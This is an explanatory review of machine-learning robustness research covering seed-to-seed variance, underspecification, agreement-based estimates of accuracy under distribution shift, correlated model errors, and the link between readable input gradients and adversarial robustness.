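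Performance fell on all ten datasets, but the models' scores mostly stayed about as close to each other as before. Koh and colleagues report an average standard deviation of 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on in-distribution data, leaving out two datasets whose shifted scores come from small subgroups and so vary more anyway. The deviations in their results table average about 2.2 and 2.1 for the same eight datasets (counting a correlation of 0.06 as 6 points), an even smaller difference. On the code-completion task, the models performed worse on unfamiliar repositories but varied less, so a developer who looked only at the spread would have thought them more dependable there.

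Koh and colleagues suggest that their set-up may have narrowed the spread. Each training set mixes several sources, such as many cameras or hospitals, and they used a separate set of shifted data to help choose settings and stopping points. The sensor example shows how variety could narrow the spread. Adding a single training example with the second sensor reversed imposes the condition w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub> = 1, which leaves (1, 0) as the only weights that fit all the data. This makes the model both consistent and robust. The variety of sources in WILDS may have contributed to the consistency, but large losses on shifted data remained.

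### Retrained language models

The widest spread in accuracy on any of these stress tests comes from a language task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether the first of two sentences implies the second. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples.

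McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which is designed to catch models that assume one sentence implies another because they share words. In the simplest case, the two sentences swap subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A model that relies entirely on shared words would get 0%, and guessing would get 50%. The training data evidently did not determine whether a model should use word order, much as the sensor data did not determine which sensor a model should rely on.

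This range is an extreme, and it doesn't mean that some of the models were robust. HANS has six broad categories, and performance was reasonably consistent in five of them. In the sixth, which contains the swapped sentences, overall accuracy ran from 5% to 55%, so even the best model did only slightly better than guessing. On MNLI, all 100 models gave the wrong answer to the same 526 of 9,815 examples, which is about a third of the errors a typical model made. McCoy and colleagues note that some of those examples arguably have incorrect labels, while others require counting or knowledge of the world.

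In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the most variable HANS category. They found that the two groups process sentences differently, mainly in the later layers, and they could detect this difference with MNLI sentences alone.

McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained BERT, so their experiment did not measure variation from pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. For each of the 100 models, they measured how strongly its judgements about sentences such as "a doctor is walking" correlated with the share of women in each profession. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although the models' agreement with human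 ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected how strongly a model relied on gender.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe seed effects in a model much larger than BERT, which has at most 340 million parameters. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a preprint from the company Sophea AI, they fine-tuned an open 36-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to reason in Greek and ran one configuration with three seeds. The scores on a Greek benchmark of mathematics, commonsense and logic were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range exceeded every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions.

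The low-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others, so its lower score does not just reflect weaker reasoning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also found that changing the seed could make a model more likely to answer "unknown" to logic questions. In one case this cut the share of true statements the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. However, all three models wrote their reasoning in Greek, at similar lengths. A pipeline can therefore be reproducible in some respects but not others, and only the behaviour that matters for the application is worth checking.

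This experiment does not establish underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues define it. Their protocol requires models with nearly equal ordinary scores, but here the ordinary benchmark score varied between runs. It seems more likely that fine-tuning was unstable, and a developer could have discarded the bad run without any stress test.

### How much of the spread comes from the test set

Two equally good models can score differently on a finite test because each happens to get different items wrong. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) examined how much of the variation between seeds arises this way. He trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths. With the longest training, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the highest and lowest scores were 1.4 points apart.

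Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds gave better models, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. However, the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best of them wasn't above average there. But with much shorter training, a run that did well on one half usually did well on the other, so some of those models were really better.

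He also found that a simple model accounts for nearly all the variation in the fully trained networks. Suppose that a share ε<sub>i</sub> of retrained models get image i wrong, and that errors on different images are independent from run to run. Then the variance of accuracy on n images is

$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For the longest training runs, the predicted standard deviation in test-set accuracy was 0.145 points and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan estimates that the variance in accuracy is about 20 times smaller on the full distribution the test images come from than on the test set, so the standard deviation there would be roughly 0.03 points.

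The formula also helps check whether chance could explain the spread in stress-test results. If average accuracy is p on n images, chance errors alone can produce a standard deviation of at most √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% accuracy, this is 0.4 points on 10,000 images and 2.3 points on 300. A small stress set can therefore show several times the spread of a large ordinary test set even when the models are equally robust. For the 50,000 pixelated ImageNet images, where average accuracy is 19.7%, the limit is 0.2 points, well below the observed 2.4.

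Jordan's result is consistent with the stress-test findings. He reports that it does not hold when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data, or when training is unstable, as with the large version of BERT. In both cases, retrained models differ in real accuracy. Using a test that reassigns errors among models at random, D'Amour and colleagues also found that variation on ordinary ImageNet images was in line with chance, while variation on ObjectNet was larger than chance would explain.

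### Certified robustness across seeds

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes a model's prediction on a particular input. Certified robustness is the share of test inputs with such a proof. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much this share depends on the seed. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and another ten to recognise frost in images of the Martian surface. They then used a verification program to try to certify each network's predictions on 100 test images.

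On MNIST, the standard deviation was 0.057 points for accuracy and up to 28.9 points for certified robustness. The best and worst networks differed by 83 points in certified robustness, so the best had certificates for at least 83 of the 100 images and the worst for at most 17. The table lists the results for MNIST and half of those for the Mars images. The "chance limit" column gives the bound above for 100 images. The last column gives the correlation, across the ten networks, between the number of certificates on the first 50 images and the number on the other 50.

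| Images | Largest change per pixel | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Chance limit (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 3.9 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 5.0 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.311 |
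| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 0.733 |

The spread on MNIST is far too large to be due to chance, and networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other half. For the Mars images, most of the deviations are close to what independent chance could produce.

Two choices in the experiment make the contrast with accuracy look starker than it is. Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached a set test accuracy (99.4% on MNIST), which probably kept the accuracies close together. They also chose perturbation sizes at which certification falls steeply. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean certified share on MNIST drops by about 30 points for each 0.001. A deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a real but much less dramatic difference of roughly 0.001, or a seventh, in the size of perturbation the networks can withstand.

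The verifier had five minutes for each input, so some images may lack a certificate because it ran out of time. Some of the spread may therefore reflect how easy a network is to verify, which may differ from how well it resists attack.

Le and Cao compare their deviations with the improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, and rightly complain that none of the papers reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and they conclude that such gains are probably unconvincing. However, their own networks had ordinary training, while much of the work they survey uses methods designed to make networks easier to certify. The experiment does not show whether seeds matter more or less under such training. The case is also thin without the MNIST result. The Mars deviation of 11.8 points is the largest of six, but it is barely significantly different from an 8.5-point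 gain (p = 0.046) and not significantly different from a 9.85-point gain (p = 0.17).

They also warn that a seed that happens to do well on one test set may not do well on another. They report the supporting correlations inconsistently, as 96.3% and 45.5% in their discussion of earlier work but as minimums of 96.6% and 31.1% in their results. The difference hardly matters with ten networks, because a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with true values from about −0.40 to 0.79.

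The MNIST pipeline is about as irreproducible as it could be, yet its best network has robustness proofs for most of the images tested. Those proofs hold regardless of how the other nine seeds turned out. A large spread across seeds is therefore a much stronger reason to distrust an untested model from the pipeline than to distrust one that somebody has tested directly.

### How many seeds are needed

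A standard deviation estimated from a few seeds is very uncertain. If the results are normally distributed, multiplying the measured standard deviation by the lower and upper factors in this table gives the ends of the 95% interval for the true value.

| Seeds | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.28 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 1.25 |

If five retrained models have a standard deviation of 3 points in fog, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 to 8.6. Comparing pipelines is harder still. For a difference to be significant at the 5% level, one pipeline's measured deviation must be about twice the other's with ten seeds each, and about three times with five. With three seeds it must be about six times the other's, so a considerable difference could go undetected in the WILDS results for any single dataset, though the average over eight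 datasets is more informative.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated how many seeds they would need to compare versions of their Greek model. The standard deviation across their three seeds was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If the true value is 4.4, a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would require about 11 seeds for each version, and an effect of 3.2 points would require about 40. They did not have the resources for either. Across the 95% interval, the number needed for the larger effect ranges from 3 to about 400.

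More training data can also widen the spread between runs. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, repeated training 50 times at each of several data sizes on six regression datasets, using a new training sample and a new random start each time. They scored how well each model predicted a range of likely values. For some methods, the variance rose to a peak at an intermediate data size and then fell. At the worst peak, on a dataset of bicycle rentals in Seoul, a single run had a 5.9% chance of scoring within 10% of the average over all runs. The spread that a developer measures on a small pilot dataset may therefore be a poor guide to the spread on the full dataset.

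Intervals that assume a bell curve are also misleading when most seeds work and a few fail badly, as with the squiggle-trained transformer. One failure in five runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. If one seed in five fails, five runs will all succeed about a third of the time. Having at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure takes 14 runs if one seed in five fails, and 29 if one in ten fails. Even after ten runs without a failure, a quarter of all seeds could still give a bad model.

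## Agreement between trained models as an estimate of accuracy on new data

Developers can also compare models on unlabelled inputs, which are often the only data they have from the changed conditions. Two models' agreement is the share of inputs on which they give the same prediction, right or wrong, and their disagreement is the remaining share. Developers can calculate both without knowing the correct answers, which they usually need to measure the spread of stress-test scores.

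Because at least one of two models that disagree must be wrong, their disagreement rate D cannot exceed the sum of their error rates:

$$D \le e_1+e_2$$

Disagreement of 12% therefore proves a mean error of at least 6%, while full agreement proves nothing about error.

If a task has only two classes, such as "cow" and "not a cow", two models that disagree cannot both be wrong, and the relation becomes exact:

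$$\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}=\frac{D}{2}+S$$

Here S is the share of inputs that both models get wrong. If D is 12%, the mean error is 6% when S is zero and 26% when S is 20%. Unlabelled data is enough to measure D but not S, so any method that estimates error from agreement must assume something about the errors the models share.

### Disagreement as a direct estimate of error

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the rate at which two trained models disagree roughly equals their test error, so two models that are each wrong on 10% of inputs usually disagree on about 10% of them. With two classes, this would mean that the models make about half of their errors on the same inputs.

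Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had already observed this for networks trained on separate samples. Jiang and colleagues expected much less disagreement between networks trained on the same sample, but found only slightly less. The table gives their averages for a standard image classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

| What differed between the two networks | Test error (%) | Disagreement (%) |
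|---|---|---|
| Training sample and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| Training sample only | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Order of the data only | 33.5 | 30.2 |

Summers and Dinneen's networks fit the same pattern, with an error of about 10% and disagreement of 10.7%. Disagreement also tracked smaller differences in error between networks of different widths, depths and training settings, with R² (the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for) generally above 0.85. R² was this high partly because some networks were trained with altered copies of the images and others without. Within either group, it was nearer 0.7.

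Jiang and colleagues explain the equality through calibration. Suppose a developer retrains a two-class model many times. On each photograph that 80% of the retrained models label "cow", two models picked at random disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. The group of models is calibrated if 80% of these photographs show cows. In that case, 20% of the models are wrong about each cow and 80% are wrong about each of the other animals, so the average error is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. If a share q of the models labels a photograph "cow", the disagreement rate and the average error are both 2q(1 − q). They are equal for every q, so they are equal over the whole dataset.

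Disagreement matches error only on average. For each cow in this example, the error is 20% and the disagreement is 32%, while for each of the other animals the error is 80%. Jiang and colleagues prove a version for many classes and show that the expected gap between disagreement and error is at most a measure of how far the group is from calibration. For the networks in the table, this limit was three to four times the actual gap. The proof concerns the average over all pairs of models, and they do not explain why a single pair gives such a good estimate.

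Now suppose only half of the beach photographs that 80% of the models call a cow are cows. Disagreement on them is still 32%, because it depends only on the predictions, but the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 50%. The estimate is therefore only as good as the calibration on the new data, which nobody can check without labels.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the argument circular for this reason. A developer who has the labels to check calibration might as well use them to measure the error. They also give a much shorter proof, which shows more clearly that disagreement measures the error the group would have if its own vote shares were the true frequencies of the labels. Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about the circularity after seeing a draft of this criticism.

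Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration can be assumed by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. On both datasets, calibration got worse as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. But error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, so disagreement tracked error better than the theory can explain.

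The evidence on larger shifts is mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style at a time from PACS, a dataset with the same seven classes in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to error for most combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. A developer without labels could not have known for which combinations disagreement would differ from error.

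### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that agreement and accuracy fall in the same way when the data shift. It builds on a finding by John Miller and colleagues that, for many shifts, plotting many models' accuracy on shifted data against their in-distribution accuracy gives points close to a straight line. This line could be used to estimate a new model's accuracy on the shifted data, but drawing it requires labels from those data. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks lies on nearly the same line, which a developer can draw without those labels.

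The method has five steps:

1. Collect several models for the same task, and measure the accuracy of each on labelled in-distribution data.
2. For every pair of models, compute the agreement on in-distribution data and on unlabelled shifted data.
3. Apply the probit transform Φ<sup>−1</sup> to every percentage. This converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 90% becomes 1.28. It spreads out values near 100% and makes the points fit a line better.
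4. Fit a line to the transformed agreements, with slope a and bias b.
5. Put each model's in-distribution accuracy into the same line to predict its shifted accuracy.

Written out, the last step is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy}) + b$$

CIFAR-10.1 is a set of new photographs collected by a process meant to repeat how CIFAR-10 was made. Its agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and a bias of −0.205. For a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy, the line gives 0.857 × 1.282 − 0.205 = 0.893, which transforms back to an accuracy of 81.4%. The true accuracy line, which requires labels, has a slope of 0.842 and a bias of −0.216, and gives 80.6%.

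A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the particular models' agreement on the shifted data. Suppose two models with 90% accuracy agree on 88% of in-distribution inputs and 78% of shifted ones. In transformed units, their accuracy exceeds their agreement by 1.282 − 1.175 = 0.107 on in-distribution data. ALine-D multiplies this gap by the slope and adds the result, 0.091, to the transformed agreement on shifted data, 0.772. The sum, 0.863, corresponds to an average accuracy of 80.6%. This is below the 81.4% from the line alone because these two models agree slightly less on the shifted data than the line predicts. Each pair of models gives one such equation, and with at least three models ALine-D can solve for the accuracy of each.

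Baek and colleagues tested the idea on hundreds of networks and more than 20 shifts. The table covers the eight shifts in their main analysis. Its last two columns give the average size of the prediction error, in percentage points, for ALine-D and for a method that uses agreement itself as the estimate of accuracy.

| Shifted data | R² of accuracy line | R² of agreement line | ALine-D error | Plain agreement error |
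|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another re-collection) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 (ImageNet re-collected) | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.45 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.32 | 2.57 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 6.79 |
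| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 7.35 |

The lines fit badly for the tissue slides and the camera-trap photographs, two of the WILDS datasets. In both cases a developer can detect the problem without any labels, because the agreement points are visibly scattered. Baek and colleagues present this check as the method's main advantage over others, which give no such warning. They add that ALine-D is more accurate than the alternatives even where the fit is poor, but in their results for the camera-trap photographs, the models' average confidence gave a slightly more accurate estimate, with an error of 4.46 points.

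The check is also incomplete, because agreement can closely follow a line that differs from the accuracy line. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement points lie almost perfectly on a line. At 90% in-distribution accuracy, that line gives 80.2% accuracy on the new photographs, while the accuracy line gives 75.7%. This difference cannot be detected without labels. A good fit shows that agreement changes in a regular way from one dataset to the other. The match between this line and the accuracy line is an empirical regularity, and Baek and colleagues found that the two lines had different slopes or intercepts for other kinds of model, such as random forests. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) studies a simplified network in which only the last layer learns, and proves that the lines for disagreement and error can have different intercepts.

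No method that uses only unlabelled data can avoid this problem entirely, since the same inputs and predictions are compatible with many different sets of correct labels. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) includes a theorem that estimating a classifier's inaccuracy takes a minimum number of labelled points, however many unlabelled ones are available. Often few labels are needed. For a model that is 80% accurate, a random sample of 500 labelled images estimates accuracy with an average error of about 1.4 points, which is as good as ALine-D's result in fog and requires no assumption about the shift.

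The method also depends on ordinary accuracy predicting shifted accuracy well, which underspecification rules out. McCoy and colleagues' 100 language models had similar ordinary accuracy but differed widely on the stress test, so a line that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy would give nearly the same figure for all of them.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

Baek and colleagues mostly used networks trained from scratch for a long time. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, and fine-tune it briefly. Copies fine-tuned from the same model may stay so similar that they make the same mistakes on shifted data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines whether the method still works and compares three ways of making the copies differ. Each copy can start with different random weights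 in its last layer (the head), see the training data in a different order, or train on a different tenth of the data.

The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so a 10% error for a model with 60% accuracy is 6 percentage points. The image models are linear classifiers on top of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. The others are small language models.

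| What differed between copies | CIFAR-10 with corruptions | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the head | 14.64 | 6.34 | 3.48 | 11.70 |
| Order of the data | 37.01 | 10.30 | 9.59 | 15.40 |
| Subset of the data | 35.85 | 16.21 | 13.94 | 15.50 |

Only random heads reliably produced an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. The paper offers no theory of why. This result is surprising because, in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, disagreement was closest to error when the models were trained on different data.

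When only the order or the subset varied, the agreement points for the image models still lay close to a line, but that line was near the diagonal, where agreement is the same on shifted and in-distribution data. The copies kept agreeing with each other while their accuracy fell. A developer who checked only how well the line fits would have trusted it and predicted almost no drop in accuracy. This is a more serious version of the CIFAR-10.2 problem, because the developer's choice of what to vary determines whether the method works.

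The check on the fit was useful with random heads. In a final comparison that left out the corruptions with a poor fit, ALine-D's error on CIFAR-10 was 5.4%. On questions about Reddit posts, its error was 3.6%, compared with 9.2% for the best method based on the models' confidence. The results on images were less impressive. On satellite photographs, ALine-D had an error of 14.3%, compared with 7.3% for the simpler version that uses only the line.

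Combining different language models, such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, also worked once each had been fine-tuned on the task. The method failed for pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned. The paper advises against using agreement as the only sign of performance on shifted data.

### Tests on a wider range of shifts

Studies of these methods have relied heavily on artificial corruptions such as fog and blur. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A correlation of 1 means the method ranks the models in exactly the right order, 0 means its ranking is no better than random, and −1 means its ranking is reversed.

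Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if its rank correlation exceeds 0.7. Agreement passed this threshold on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. The other nine include some of the cases where a warning would matter most.

| Shifted data | Rank correlation for agreement |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.991 |
| Cell images from new experimental batches (RxRx1) | 0.979 |
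| Familiar objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 0.973 |
| Camera traps in new places (iWildCam) | 0.508 |
| Photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong (ImageNet-A) | 0.197 |
| Blond men, in a test of hair colour (CelebA) | 0.162 |
| Women with an illness, in chest X-rays (CheXpert) | −0.530 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | −0.637 |

On the last two datasets, a developer who picked the models with the best agreement scores would have tended to pick the worst ones.

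Yu and colleagues suspect that models learn shortcuts on CelebA and similar datasets. Most blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so models learn to use sex as a clue to hair colour and confidently label blond men "not blond". To test this, Yu and colleagues divided PACS by class, which also produces narrow groups of images but without a strong shortcut. Agreement still ranked the models fairly well in every class, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.92.

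The arithmetic of two-class tasks may explain why a correlation can turn negative. Suppose two models have the same accuracy p and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Accuracy of each model | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 90% | 82% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 10% | 82% |

When accuracy is below 50%, models agree more as they get worse. A shortcut can easily push accuracy below 50% in a group for which it points to the wrong answer, such as blond men. This cannot fully explain the results on tissue slides, because models usually do better than chance on slides from the new hospital.

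The benchmark scores how well a method ranks models, but a method can rank them perfectly and still overestimate every model's accuracy by 20 points. Yu and colleagues also describe their agreement method inconsistently, in one place as agreement-on-the-line and in another as the plain equality between disagreement and error, so it is unclear which method the scores belong to. They find that good rankings need not depend on calibration. Agreement ranked models better on the cell images than on artistic renderings of ImageNet objects (0.979 against 0.926), although calibration was much worse on the cell images.

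### Errors that models share

All of these methods fail when models make the same mistakes. Suppose that every retrained model misclassifies the same 20% of beach photographs, and that each independently misclassifies 5% of the rest. With two classes, each model's error is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 24%, but two models disagree on only 0.80 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 of the photographs, or 7.6%. Training more copies makes the estimate of the disagreement rate more precise but gives no information about the shared errors.

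Shortcuts in the training data are one cause, as with the green-pixel rule. Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones (simplicity bias), which makes them more likely to pick the same shortcut. Colour is a simpler clue than an animal's outline, so if both predict the label in the training data, most seeds will probably produce a model that relies on colour.

Adversarial perturbations can also produce shared errors. A perturbation designed against one network often fools other networks trained for the same task. For example, the two sensor models from the discussion of retraining predict 0.7x<sub>1</sub> + 0.3x<sub>2</sub> and 0.3x<sub>1</sub> + 0.7x<sub>2</sub>. Suppose both readings are 0.05, the correct answer is positive, and an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.1. To lower the first model's output as far as possible, the attacker lowers both readings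 to −0.05. Both models then output −0.05, even though the attacker may never have seen the second. Because the models still agree, comparing them would not detect this attack, although it would detect a sensor wired backwards.

One possible remedy is to compare the model with one built differently. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying only on the model under evaluation, whose predictions become biased when the data shift. It adds a separate foundation model as a second source of evidence. How much this helps depends on whether the second model makes different mistakes from the first.

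*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' results on public benchmarks and finds that models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Their overall agreement was higher still, so using their disagreement to estimate error would have given a rate below 0.13%. The paper found no public statement of any direct relationship between the two models, so a developer could have assumed that their errors were independent.

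The pattern recurs in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. If the three are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. The correlation probably overstates how far the models share a bias, because an unforeseeable event causes errors in all their forecasts.

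A developer who can label only a few inputs should therefore choose ones where the models agree. Suppose two models disagree on 8% of the photographs in a two-class task. Exactly one model is right on each of those photographs, so they contribute 4 percentage points to the mean error, and labelling them would only show which model is better. The mean error is uncertain because both models could be wrong on some of the other 92%. If the developer labels 100 of those at random and both models are right on all of them, the error rate there is below 3% with 95% confidence. The mean error is then between 4% and about 6.7%.

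## Readable input gradients and resistance to adversarial perturbation

Comparing retrained models can miss an adversarial perturbation that works on all of them. Input gradients are more directly relevant to such attacks because they give the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's output fastest. A saliency map of an ordinary image classifier's gradient usually looks like noise. But Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers and could recognise structures from the photograph.

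Adversarial training trains a model on perturbed copies of the training images. To perturb an image, the algorithm takes several small steps in the direction that increases the model's error, and after each step it keeps the image within a permitted distance of the original. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on the perturbed image. The procedure does not optimize for readable gradients, which Tsipras and colleagues described as an unexpected benefit.

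Researchers also judge readability by following the gradient for many steps, changing a photograph until the model confidently assigns it to another class. The result is a grainy version of the original if the network is ordinary, but it shows visible features of the new class if the network was adversarially trained. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that papers use the term "perceptually aligned gradients" both for this effect and for gradients that are themselves readable.

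To find out whether the effect is peculiar to adversarial training, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, turned to randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the network's outputs. This gives a certificate. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two highest average class scores are p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, no perturbation shorter than

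$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can change the prediction. With σ = 0.5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, that length is 0.64. Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet classifier and found that following its gradient also produced recognisable objects. With more noise, a single coherent object tended to appear, while less noise gave scattered features.

The gradient of a smoothed classifier is the average of the network's gradients over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad, a popular way of cleaning up saliency maps, computes the same kind of average for ordinary networks. It can therefore produce a readable map for a brittle network, but the map describes the smoothed classifier, and the network in use is still brittle.

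### The linear case

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the link with a linear classifier. It computes f(x) = w·x and chooses between two classes by the sign, so its input gradient is w. A perturbation e changes the output by w·e, which is at most ‖w‖‖e‖ in size. To flip the prediction, the attacker has to cancel an output of size |w·x|, so the length of the smallest perturbation that does this is

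$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the input. The closer the gradient is to being parallel to the input, the further the attacker has to move. A gradient that is parallel to a photograph looks like the photograph when someone draws it.

The two-sensor models from the discussion of retraining, whose weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> add up to 1, show the size of the effect. Suppose both sensors read 1 and only the sign of the prediction matters.

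| Gradient (w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>) | Angle to the input (1, 1) | Smallest change that cancels the output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0° | 1.41 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 22° | 1.31 |
| (−3, 4) | 82° | 0.20 |

All three models output 1. For the last one, changing the readings from (1, 1) to (1.12, 0.84) brings the output to zero, and any further change in that direction flips the sign. The distance measures how hard it is to change a prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

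The result also depends on how perturbation size is measured. Many attacks on images can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. For the sensors, the smallest such amount that cancels the output is |w·x| divided by |w<sub>1</sub>| + |w<sub>2</sub>|. This is 1 for both the weights (0.5, 0.5) and the weights (1, 0), although the gradient (1, 0) is 45° away from the input. A better aligned gradient therefore does not always make a model more robust to this kind of attack.

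### Where the argument weakens for deep networks

Most networks add constants, called biases, to their intermediate values. With a bias b, the distance from an input x to the decision boundary becomes |w·x + b|/‖w‖. Adding a bias of 20 to the model with weights (−3, 4) raises the distance at (1, 1) from 0.2 to 4.2 without changing the gradient. This makes the prediction hard to flip even though the gradient looks nothing like the input.

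With several classes, the saliency map usually shows the gradient of the predicted class's score, but an attacker only needs to close the gap between two scores. Suppose class A has the score 3x<sub>1</sub> + 3x<sub>2</sub> and class B has −x<sub>1</sub> + 6x<sub>2</sub>. At (1, 1), A scores 6 and B scores 5, and the gradient of A's score is parallel to the input. But the gradient of the gap is (4, −3), which has length 5, so a perturbation of length 0.2 can close it.

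Deep networks are also not linear, though many are made of linear pieces. For these networks, the formula is exact only if the nearest decision boundary (where the predicted class changes) lies within the same piece as the input. Etmann and colleagues note that this is typically not the case in practice.

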